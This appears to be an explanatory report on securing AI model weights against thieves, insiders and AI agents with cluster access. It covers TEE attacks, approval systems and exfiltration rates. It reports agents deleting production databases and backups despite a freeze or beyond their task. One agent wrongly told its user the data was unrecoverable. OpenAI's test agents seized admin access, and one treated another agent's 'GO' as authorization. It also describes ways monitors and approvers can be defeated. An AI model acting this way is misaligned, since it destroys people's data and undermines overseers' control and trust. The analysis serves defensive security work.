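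The chip's manufacturer has to sign the firmware, but the chip's signature checks can be faulty. According to Unmitigated Risk, Google disclosed in February 2025 that AMD's processors used an insecure hash to check updates to their internal code, so an attacker could load malicious code beneath the protected virtual machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the secret behind attestation on an older AMD server chip using software alone.

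### TEE.fail and the $1,000 memory probe

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area such as a confidential virtual machine. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the TEEs in current Intel and AMD servers. They put a circuit board called an interposer between a memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted data that passed through. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

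The attack works because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. When Intel's attestation software signs a statement, it fills a table with calculated values, then reads entries in an order that depends on a secret number chosen for that signature. Chuang and colleagues recorded each entry's encrypted form and worked out the secret number by watching which entries the processor read. Anyone who knows that number can calculate the private key from the signature. The researchers also had to change the host's operating system to put the table on the memory module they were watching. An outside hacker would find this combination difficult, but an administrator with root who can enter the machine room has everything needed.

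An attacker with a stolen key can sign a false report on any computer. Chuang and colleagues ran AI programs with no protection while presenting a genuine NVIDIA report borrowed from a different machine. A thief who wanted a laboratory's weights might not have to touch its servers. The thief could buy a server with the same kind of processor, extract its key at home and send a forged report to the laboratory's key service. A service that accepts any genuine Intel processor would send back the key to the weights.

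Chuang and colleagues suggest the best defence against this version, which is for the key service to accept only processors that the laboratory knows are in its own secure buildings. The thief would then have to install the interposer in one of those buildings. That would be considerably harder if two people had to be present whenever someone touched a protected server, as Thiergart and colleagues propose.

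WireTap and Battering RAM, two similar attacks that worked on an older type of memory, came out a few weeks earlier, according to The Hacker News (2025). Battering RAM uses its interposer to make several addresses point to the same memory location, then exploits the overlap to extract secrets.

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope, and SC Media reports that neither intends to issue a fix. Intel also told the researchers that a software update can't change the encryption in existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says an earlier Intel design for personal computers resisted the attack by encrypting data differently each time it was written. Intel discontinued that design partly because it reduced performance, and *TEE Anchor* says that waiting for new hardware is unrealistic.

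The manufacturers' position is consistent with what they have said about server TEEs, which rely on the data center for physical security. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the data center's operator. It protects their weights from people who could otherwise have read them remotely, but not from the smaller group who can open the server. AWS also relies on physical controls. Its *Nitro System security in context* describes strict checks at the edge of each site and at building entrances.

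Apple planned for an attacker with physical access. It takes high-resolution images of a node's components before sealing it, fits a tamper switch, and inspects the node again at the data center with an outside observer present. It also prevents anyone from steering a particular user's requests to a particular node, so that one compromised node exposes only a small share of requests. Preventing such steering wouldn't help a laboratory protect model weights, because a thief could take them all from any server that holds the whole model.

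In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers, using NVIDIA GPUs and the Intel technology that TEE.fail had broken. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the system supplements confidential computing with other safeguards. Apple keeps a ledger of all hardware in the fleet and requires attestation backed by at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data. The system also uses Google's Titan security chip, so a forged Intel report shouldn't be enough to pass attestation. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that the companies built an open-source version of the host software for outsiders to inspect. Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

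### Serving a finished model and training a new one

Servers without a login suit running a finished model. The same program may run for weeks, and operators mostly need to know how fast it is, how many errors it produces and whether a GPU is overheating. They can restart or reinstall a faulty node without looking inside it. Meta's WhatsApp Private Processing is a system of this kind for AI features that work on private messages. The Linux Foundation's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026 Schedule Showcases Next Era of AI Sovereignty* lists a talk on it by Meta's engineers and a talk by Google on using TEEs for AI in large Kubernetes clusters.

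Servers without an administrator login are a poor fit for training, because researchers may change the code several times a day and each change produces a new measurement that somebody has to approve. Engineers also lose the tools they use to find out why a run is slow. Confidential computing disables detailed profiling of GPU programs because a profiler could leak protected memory. Asad and Grunseid had to put the GPU into a special debug mode to find the source of their own delays.

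A laboratory could copy AWS's approach and do its debugging on a second image that has a shell and a profiler. The key service would give that image access only to a small test model. If a fault appears only with the full model, several people could approve giving the debug image access to the real weights on a few nodes for a few hours, and the operator would reinstall those nodes afterwards. During those hours, an engineer with root could read the weights on those nodes.

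For now, the practical choice for many laboratories is probably to remove administrator logins from the servers that run finished models and keep tightly controlled logins on the training cluster. This would protect many copies of the weights, since a popular model may run in many data centers with different administrators. A dishonest engineer on the training cluster could still copy the weights before the model reached any of those servers.

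## AI agents as cluster administrators

Someone still has to find out why a training run has stalled, and since 2025 companies have begun to give some of that work to AI agents. An agent is a language model that can use tools. It reads an alert, runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next command. Reflection's recovery software and the automation behind Google's zero-touch rules follow steps that engineers wrote and reviewed beforehand. Nobody can review an agent's commands that way, because the agent chooses them as it works. To repair nodes, an agent needs much the same privileged access as an engineer.

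Google wants agents to take over routine work from its on-call staff. In *Agents in Action*, Peetz and Medrano Llamas list capacity alerts, stuck software rollouts and low-impact tickets as examples.

### Google's autonomy levels

*AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) explains how Google decides what an agent may do on its own. It defines five levels of autonomy.

| Level | What software does | What people do |
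|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Watches for faults | Investigate, choose a repair and carry it out |
| L1, assisted | Also investigates and suggests a cause | Choose the repair and carry it out |
| L2, partial | Also carries out the repair | Approve each plan first |
| L3, high | Also approves its own repairs in well-defined cases | Handle new kinds of fault and those that need several steps |
| L4, full | Manages the whole incident, and tries another repair if the first fails | Set the limits in advance |

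Google's main repair agent, AI Operator, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. To move up to L3 for a type of incident, an agent needs a statistically significant record of success against repairs that human experts have confirmed. An agent gets no credit for suggesting only "roll back" if the right answer was to roll back a particular program to a particular version.

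This test measures how well an agent handles past incidents. It is weaker evidence of what an agent would do if an intruder planted false instructions in a log it reads, a risk that Papapanagiotou and colleagues acknowledge.

### One repair through Actus

AI Operator can't run repair scripts directly. It sends each request to Actus, a service that checks and carries out changes to production, much as a safe proxy does for a person.

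When AI Operator tries to move user traffic away from a group of servers it has flagged as failing, it uses its own identity, separate from any engineer's, and receives only the permissions it needs, when it needs them. Google forbids agents to use their developers' standing credentials, because one bad instruction could then bring down services worldwide. The separate identity also lets a reviewer tell an agent's actions from a person's.

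Actus turns the request into an exact plan, then does a dry run to predict the effects of the change without making it. It then checks that the action relates to an open incident and doesn't conflict with another change in progress. If the risk looks high, Actus downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval. After the change, it keeps checking whether the repair worked.

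Agents also have their own rate limits, and circuit breakers stop any agent that repeats an action in a loop. If several things go wrong at once, engineers can use what Google calls a "Red Button" to pause every agent's actions, block new ones or withdraw L3 permissions across the fleet.

The same underlying safety checks, such as whether the remaining servers have enough capacity, apply to people and agents, so neither can get round a rule by using the other's tools. The requirement for an open incident is easier to defeat. Google's agents can file bugs and update incident records, so an operator who copies this check should make sure an agent can't open the incident that justifies its own request.

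Actus mainly protects against outages. Reading a checkpoint on an AI cluster disrupts nothing, so it could pass a capacity check and a dry run. Another Google agent gathers evidence about alerts and can't change anything, but read-only access is enough to steal weights. An operator would have to add a separate rule that keeps agents away from the weights.

### Results and lost practice

Google's published results are self-reported and come from tools that help people diagnose faults. In a controlled comparison, AI-written suggestions of the cause reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10 percent. Dashboards that automatically collect the relevant evidence reduced it by about 44 percent for the incidents they support. AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report its success rate or how often it made an incident worse.

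They also call it counterproductive to preserve engineers' manual repair skills artificially, and want engineers to design safety limits instead. Google's earlier chapter on automation recommended regular drills for these skills. The earlier advice seems safer for a cluster with an emergency stop, because people have to do the repairs once somebody presses the Red Button.

### Outages caused by agents

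In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's programming agent. According to his posts, which Fortune (2025) reported, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though he had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

The freeze failed because it was an instruction to the agent, and the agent's credentials still allowed it to delete the database. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that development and production databases would be separated automatically, which doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. The agent's explanation that it had panicked, which the press quoted, is poor evidence of the cause, since the agent had just been wrong about whether the data was recoverable.

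Amazon disputes the role of AI in a similar case. In mid-December 2025, engineers in its cloud division let a programming agent called Kiro change a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper's sources said that the agent had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and that nobody else had to approve the change, although such changes normally require a second approval.

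Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with manual work. It said the event affected one service, which shows customers their cloud costs, in one region. It denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. By default, Kiro asks for approval before it acts, and Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

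Although the two accounts seem to conflict, both describe an agent with more access than its task needed. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the system by hand, but an engineer might have hesitated before deleting a live system to fix a fault in it. A company that gives agents its engineers' permissions can't count on them to hesitate.

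A third case shows why people and agents should face the same checks. In April 2026 an agent was working on a test system for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. It used a broadly scoped access token to delete the company's production database and backups, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The hosting company, Railway, gave people 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website, but deletions through its API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway recovered the data and now applies the delay to both website and API deletions.

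### OpenAI's research clusters

Agents can also gain privileges that nobody meant to give them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face during internal tests of their hacking skills. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An alert about unusual credential use led the security team to the agents on 19 July.

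OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced standing privileges in its research environment and began improving how it collects security logs. It also strengthened the isolation around programs that run code written by models. Reducing standing privileges helps against an agent for the same reason it helps against a human intruder.

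OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's own post cites both the break-in and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts had standing privileges before or after the change, or whether the reduction covers the engineers who repair its nodes. After the Snowden leaks, the NSA reported a reduction in privileged users that auditors couldn't verify, which is a reason to want OpenAI's numbers.

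### Limits at machine speed

Narrowly scoped grants work well for agents because software can request a new grant for every command, while an engineer who had to do so would soon give up. An agent diagnosing a network card could receive permission to read only that card's error counters, then make a separate request to reset the card. The certificate for each grant could name the agent, the ticket and the engineer who assigned the work.

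Expiring grants also work for agents, but the time limits need to be much shorter. If an engineer types one command a minute, a two-hour grant allows 120 commands. An agent that runs one every two seconds would reach 120 in four minutes and 3,600 in two hours. It makes more sense to limit an agent's grant by number of actions and amount of data as well as by time.

Recordings are harder to review because agents run so many commands. If 50 agents each run a command every ten seconds around the clock, they produce 432,000 commands a day. A person who spends five seconds on each could check 4,320 in six hours, or 1 percent. Software has to check the rest, with the limits of machine summaries described earlier, and it can use a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model use it monitors.

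Monitoring also has to be running. OpenAI had not applied its existing monitors to the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and it later found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got in.

Even then, people may respond too slowly. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An hour is more than enough time to copy a model's weights. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases, which would suit agents better.

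### Human approval of an agent's requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the best figures on how people review an agent's commands. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

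The testers worked in a practice environment, so they had less at stake than an engineer on a live cluster. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its automated alternative works better. But neither fact easily explains the decline during a session, and an engineer who approves an agent's commands all night would probably show the same decline.

People seem to examine plans more closely than individual requests. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. Some of those rejections will be about style or design rather than danger, but the difference still suggests asking Brandt to approve one complete repair plan, with the result of its dry run, instead of 30 separate commands. The system would then have to block any command outside the plan.

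Human approval doesn't help if the approver trusts the same bad information as the agent. Fortune (2026) reported that, after outages on its shopping site in March 2026, Amazon said one incident involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. People who can edit the documents that agents rely on can therefore influence privileged actions, even without access to the servers.

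### A model as the approver

Companies have started to use a second model to screen an agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. Some actions, such as reading files, go ahead without a check. For riskier ones, a classifier compares the proposed action with the user's instructions and a list of forbidden behaviours, such as disabling logs or installing SSH keys. The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't see the output of earlier commands, where an attacker might have planted instructions.

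In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 dangerous commands, or 89 percent of the total, including 800 that the testers had approved. It missed only six that the testers had refused, so adding their refusals would have raised the share blocked by just over half a percentage point. At Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent from killing processes across about 2,000 containers and shutting down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. It also stopped an agent from granting full administrative control of a cloud account when the task was to set up read-only access to billing.

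The classifier did less well on real mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17 percent of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its experiment doesn't contradict this advice, because carefully reviewing two plans a day is a different task from clicking through 50 requests in a test.

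Skipping the check on file reads would be a serious gap for a cluster that holds weights. Anthropic's classifier is designed to block an agent from sending private data outside, but by then the agent already has the data, so the storage system should deny the read.

### When requester and approver are the same model

Two-person approval works because a second person is unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment, or to have taken the same bribe. Two copies of one model have the same training and may well have the same blind spots. Suppose an approving model misses 10 percent of harmful requests when its errors are unrelated to the requester's. If a share *c* of the requester's errors also fool the approver every time, the overall miss rate is

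*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.1.

When half the errors are shared, the approver misses 55 percent of harmful requests. To estimate *c*, the operator would have to test the approver on harmful requests that the requesting model produced; testing the approver alone isn't enough.

Agents may also defer to one another. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent paused because it judged its next step unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued. OpenAI also records that some agents refused to take part. An access system can avoid this failure by accepting only signed approvals from listed approvers and by keeping agents that do the work off that list.

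Papapanagiotou and colleagues require this kind of separation in software development, where the agent that writes code must be isolated from the one that tests or reviews it. Isolation stops one agent from passing its assumptions to the other, but it doesn't remove blind spots both acquired in training. A model from a different developer would probably share fewer of them. Fixed rules don't share these blind spots, but they catch only what their writers foresaw. For the few actions that could expose the weights, an operator can combine a fixed rule with a human approver and let models refuse requests but not grant them.

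If the approving model runs on a cluster where an agent has root, that agent could change the model's instructions or replace it with a program that always agrees. The approving model, the emergency stop and the service that carries out the changes therefore need to run on machines where no agent has any privileges.

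## How the controls hold against a stolen account and a dishonest administrator

Human administrators, like agents, can defeat an approval system that runs on machines they control. How well an access system protects the weights therefore depends on who attacks it and which parts they control.

Suppose Lind's cluster has most of the controls described so far. She and the 39 other administrators connect through a gateway from managed laptops, using hardware keys. They have no standing privilege. A grant lasts up to four hours, and a grant that gives access to weights needs approval from an engineer on another team. Routine repairs go through a safe proxy, but the training nodes still allow a root shell for faults that the proxy's commands can't diagnose.

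The table rates each control on its own against four adversaries who want to copy the weights. It also covers servers without a login, which the company could use for finished models. The ratings are inferences from how the controls work, not test results.

| Control | Outsider on Lind's laptop | One dishonest administrator | Two in collusion | Person who runs the access system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
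| Gateway and hardware keys | Delays: the outsider has to work through her laptop | Nothing: the administrator has a key and a laptop | Nothing, for the same reason | Nothing: can register new keys and devices |
| Grants that expire | Delays until Lind's next grant | Delays until there is a plausible repair | Delays, as for one administrator | Nothing: can write a grant |
| Second approver | Prevents false requests if the approver checks with Lind; nothing in a session she has opened | Prevents access without a good reason; nothing after approval | Nothing if the accomplice approves | Nothing: can change who approves |
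| Safe proxy | Prevents reading the weights if no command allows it | Prevents it, on the same condition | Prevents it unless the two can approve a new command | Nothing if the same person sets the proxy's rules |
| Session log on a separate server | Detects, if someone reads it in time | Detects, and may deter | Detects, unless the accomplice is the reviewer | Detects only if another team runs the log server |
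| Limit on outbound traffic | Delays | Delays network copies; nothing against a removed disk | Delays, as for one administrator | Delays only if another team sets the limit |
| Server without a login, with attestation | Prevents remote reading | Prevents remote reading, but not a physical attack | Nothing if the two can approve a harmful image | Prevents remote reading only if others approve the images |
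| Removing access when someone leaves | Nothing: Lind still works there | Prevents misuse after leaving, not before | Prevents it only if it covers both | Prevents it only if someone else can remove them |

### An intruder on Lind's laptop

An outsider who has taken over Lind's laptop can't copy her hardware key, and the gateway blocks connections from other computers. If the outsider requests a grant, Lind gets a prompt on her phone to confirm a repair she knows nothing about, and Brandt may also find the request odd.

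A session that Lind opened herself is more useful to the intruder, as the breaches at LastPass and Okta showed. If she is working through the safe proxy, the intruder can run only the commands the proxy offers. If she has a root shell on a training node, the intruder can read the weights, and the outbound limit is the main control that slows copying them.

Honeypots, which are fake resources that no honest user has a reason to open, can help with detection. Anthropic lists them among its monitoring measures. An intruder searching the storage servers might open a fake checkpoint, and the security team could treat the resulting alert as serious. Honeypots work less well against Lind herself, who may know which checkpoints are real.

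Outsiders probably account for most attacks. Gardner and colleagues cite a 2017 US survey that attributed 20 percent of electronic crimes to known or suspected insiders. The survey covered many kinds of crime, so insiders' share of model weight thefts could be quite different.

### An administrator who still works there

Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at the network equipment maker Ubiquiti, had administrative access to its systems. In December 2020 he secretly downloaded gigabytes of the company's data. The next month, while working on the team responding to the theft, he posed as an anonymous attacker and demanded nearly $2 million. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, he also caused the publication of misleading news articles about the breach, and the company lost more than $4 billion in market value as a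 result.

Sharp worked at Ubiquiti until April 2021, according to SecurityWeek's *Former Ubiquiti Employee Who Posed as Hacker Sentenced to Prison*, so his access wasn't left over from an old job. Expiring grants would have made him request access more often, but he could have cited ordinary work as the reason. A second approver might have questioned a request for so much data.

Digital Watch's *Ubiquiti employee jailed for staging ransomware attack on own company* reports that he also altered the log retention policies, which set how long a company keeps its logs, and renamed session files to implicate co-workers. According to the security site Vulners, investigators traced him through a VPN account he had bought with his own PayPal account. He couldn't edit that payment record, and putting a separate team in control of the logs would have prevented him from editing those too.

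It would be sensible to keep anyone who had access to the stolen data off the investigation until investigators have checked the logs and cleared them. This is awkward on a small team, because those people know the systems best. They can still answer questions without handling the evidence.

Sharp's ransom demand also gave investigators something to trace. An administrator who quietly sold model weights to a foreign government would leave fewer clues.

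### Access that outlasts the job

Gardner and colleagues count people who used to have authorized access as insiders. Sudhish Ramesh's job on a Cisco platform team had given him access to the Amazon-hosted servers behind Webex Teams, the company's video-meeting service. He resigned around April 2018. On 24 September he entered those systems without permission and ran code from his own Google Cloud account that deleted 456 virtual machines, the Department of Justice says. The attack deleted 16,000 customer accounts and cost Cisco $2.4 million, according to ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack*.

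Cisco should have ended Ramesh's access five months earlier. Short-lived credentials would have made this lapse matter much less, because a four-hour credential issued on his last day would have expired that day. A rule that accepted only managed laptops might also have blocked the code running in his Google account, if the rule covered Cisco's cloud management interface. The damage was easy to notice because customers lost their accounts.

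In the case of the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, the gap was a matter of minutes. They were engineers at Opexus, a contractor that hosts data for US government agencies. Opexus dismissed both in an online meeting on 18 February 2025, after learning that they had criminal convictions for hacking. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives the times:

| Time | Event |
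|---|---|
| About 4:50 p.m. | Opexus disables Sohaib's Windows account |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb succeeds |
| 4:56 to 5:52 p.m. | Muneeb deletes about 96 databases |
| 6:22 to 6:28 p.m. | Muneeb copies 1,805 files from his company laptop to a USB drive |

Muneeb deleted a database every 35 seconds on average. Requiring a second approver for each deletion would have prevented most of the damage even though his account still worked. Opexus later admitted that it had mishandled the terminations, according to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins accused of insider breach*.

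That evening Sohaib emailed dozens of federal employees and claimed that everyone used the same username and password for the databases. If he was right, Opexus needed to change that password before the meeting as well as disable both accounts. Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025) reports that the FBI was examining the claim.

The brothers were easy to expose because customers noticed the outages and the personnel department was recording the dismissal call. The department's representative left the call within two minutes of firing them, but the brothers stayed connected and the recording captured their conversation, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Teams becomes key witness in government database wipe crime*. Muneeb pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud in April 2026, and a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy and password trafficking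 in May.

None of these four men worked for an AI laboratory or took model weights. Their cases are good evidence of how administrators abuse access and how companies fail to withdraw it, but they don't show how a laboratory would respond to a quiet theft of weights.

### How much leaves during a four-hour grant

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time needed to copy it is

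*t* = 8*S* / *r*,

where *S* is the size in bytes and *r* is the transfer rate in bits per second. At 10 gigabits per second, that gives 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. The table also includes a compressed copy at four bits per weight, which is a quarter of the size.

| Transfer rate | Full copy, 2 terabytes | Four-bit copy, 500 gigabytes | Share of the full copy sent in four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
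| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | All of it, nine times over |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 90 percent |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 0.9 percent |

Expiry alone can't protect the weights. An administrator with a four-hour grant and a fast connection could finish copying them within half an hour. Cutting the grant to one hour wouldn't help at that speed, and cutting it to ten minutes would make most repairs impossible while still leaving enough time to copy the four-bit weights.

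If outbound traffic is capped at 10 megabits per second, someone with a four-hour grant can send out at most 18 gigabytes. Anthropic, which also limits traffic, says it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

The limit has to apply to the cluster's total outgoing traffic. If each of 40 administrators had a separate allowance of 10 megabits per second, someone who could use all 40 allowances could send 400 megabits per second and copy the full model in about 11 hours. The system also has to count traffic across grants. At 18 gigabytes per grant, an administrator could copy the four-bit version in 28 grants, which would take 14 weeks at two grants a week.

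A cap on total volume avoids this problem. RAND suggests a limit of less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year, which for this model would be 20 gigabytes, or about 5 kilobits per second on average. Few clusters could work with so little outgoing traffic unless the operator exempted certain flows, such as deliveries of a finished model to another data center. Someone would have to approve and watch each exemption, since a thief could use it too.

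### What a traffic limit misses

A limit on outbound traffic doesn't prevent deletion or tampering, because the commands are small and travel inward. Ramesh destroyed 456 virtual machines without taking anything out of Cisco's network. Opexus's investigation found that some of the data the Akhters deleted was lost permanently. A laboratory can protect checkpoints with backups in an account that the cluster's administrators can't change.

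Tampering is harder to notice than deletion. Someone could alter a model's weights so that the model behaved badly in rare circumstances, without changing the file's size. The operator can store a signed hash of each checkpoint when the training program writes it, and have every server check the hash before loading the file. This detects later changes to the file, but not changes made in memory before the program saved it.

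A traffic limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk. The USB drive in the Akhter case held files from a company laptop, so a limit on the data center's connection would not have applied to them. Two terabytes fit on a drive small enough to carry in a pocket. An operator can guard against this by keeping weights off laptops and encrypting the disks in the storage servers with keys held elsewhere. An administrator who can decrypt the weights and plug in a drive could still make a usable copy, so the machine room needs a second person and a search at the door.

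Some secrets are small enough to pass under any practical limit on data transfer, including a cap based on the size of the weights, so they need tight permissions. The design of a new training method may fit in a few pages of text, and a certificate authority's signing key is smaller still.

### When the approver is an accomplice

The Akhters had already worked together while both were employees. On 1 February 2025, Muneeb asked his brother Sohaib for the password of a person who had filed a complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Sohaib found it in a database that Opexus maintained and passed it on, and someone then used it to get into the complainant's email. These details come from the Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, which announced Sohaib's conviction.

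This quiet misuse resembles a theft of model weights more than the deletions do, and it took longer to discover. Claims Journal reports that the security company Mandiant investigated the breach in early 2025 and found no malicious activity by the brothers beyond the events around their dismissal. Prosecutors later proved the password offence in court.

If Opexus had required a second approver for such queries, one twin could have approved the other's. An operator can bar relatives from approving each other's requests, but it won't know about every friendship or debt, which is another reason to choose approvers at random.

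Background checks can help before collusion starts. Opexus ran seven-year checks when it hired the Akhter brothers in 2023 and 2024, and these missed their 2015 convictions, which a search for their names would have found. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, an Opexus customer, found the convictions when it ran its own check on Sohaib for a more sensitive role. Opexus has since extended its checks to ten years. That would have been long enough to find the brothers' convictions when they were hired, but a ten-year check today would miss a conviction from June 2015.

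To copy the weights quickly from Lind's cluster without leaving evidence, a dishonest pair would need a grant, an approval, a higher traffic limit and a way to remove log entries. If a separate team controls each of these, two people can control only two of them. Lind and an accomplice who approves her request could open a root shell, but at 10 megabits per second the full copy would take 18.5 days, and the log would record their session. The four-bit copy would finish sooner, so someone would have to review the outgoing traffic more than once a week to catch it in time.

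### Dividing control of the access system

The person who runs the access system can approve their own access, so they could do more alone than Lind could with an accomplice. If they also control the logs and the traffic limit, they can copy the weights at full speed and delete the record of the transfer. Anthropic's 2025 security standard left insiders with this much access out of scope.

A laboratory can split the work between two groups with no members in common. One group creates access and runs the approval software, the certificate authority and the staff directory. The other limits and records access and runs the log server and the outbound controls. A dishonest member of the first group could get root on a node but couldn't lift the outbound controls or erase the log. Someone dishonest in the second group could lift those controls but would have no login to the nodes.

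The list of approved server images doesn't belong to either group. Someone who controlled it could approve an image that sends the weights out, and a member of the second group could then raise the limit to let them through. Any change to the list should therefore need a signature from each group.

Most cloud services also have an owner account that can override every other account. The owner account's hardware key can go in the safe with the emergency credentials, with one custodian from each group and an alert to someone outside both groups.

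If two people must sign every change and one may be on holiday, each of the two groups needs at least three members. A large laboratory can spare six people, but that is a lot for a company with 15 engineers. A small company could hire an outside firm to run the logs and the traffic limit. The firm would see sensitive records, but it wouldn't need access to the weights.

Each group should also check the other's work. The second group can compare every login with an approved request, and the first can receive an alert whenever someone changes the log retention period. At Ubiquiti, such an alert could have gone to someone other than Sharp.

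### Tests, and the cost to researchers

AI laboratories' published accounts of their tests contain little about dishonest administrators, but auditors of the NSA found that two-person access controls repeatedly failed in practice.

The three prosecutions suggest some simple tests. An operator could disable a test account and time how long it takes until the gateway, Kubernetes, the cloud account and the storage servers all reject it. In a real dismissal, they should all reject the employee's account before the dismissal meeting begins. The operator could also have someone change the log retention period and see who notices, or try a former employee's credentials from an unmanaged computer.

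Another test would give a tester root access on a node with a dummy file the size of the weights, then measure how much of it the tester can copy out before the security team intervenes. If the team takes an hour to respond, the tester could copy out 4.5 gigabytes, or about 0.2 percent of the model, over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second, compared with two complete copies over an unrestricted 10-gigabit connection.

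These controls take up researchers' time. Anthropic says its extra code reviews didn't significantly slow its engineers, but it gives no figures, and the statement doesn't cover approvals for access to weights. If 200 researchers each made two requests a week, and each request took ten minutes of the researcher's time and five of the approver's, the total would be 100 hours a week, or the work of two and a half full-time employees.

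A strict traffic limit could disrupt work more. Researchers who study how a model works often record its internal calculations, which can produce very large files. At 10 megabits per second, a 100-gigabyte file takes 22 hours to leave the cluster, even if nobody else is using the connection. Shared equally among 200 people, the connection carries less than 4 gigabytes per person each week. The laboratory can avoid much of the delay by putting the analysis software inside the protected network, so researchers only need to take out charts and text. A large transfer would also be easier to spot with so little normal traffic.
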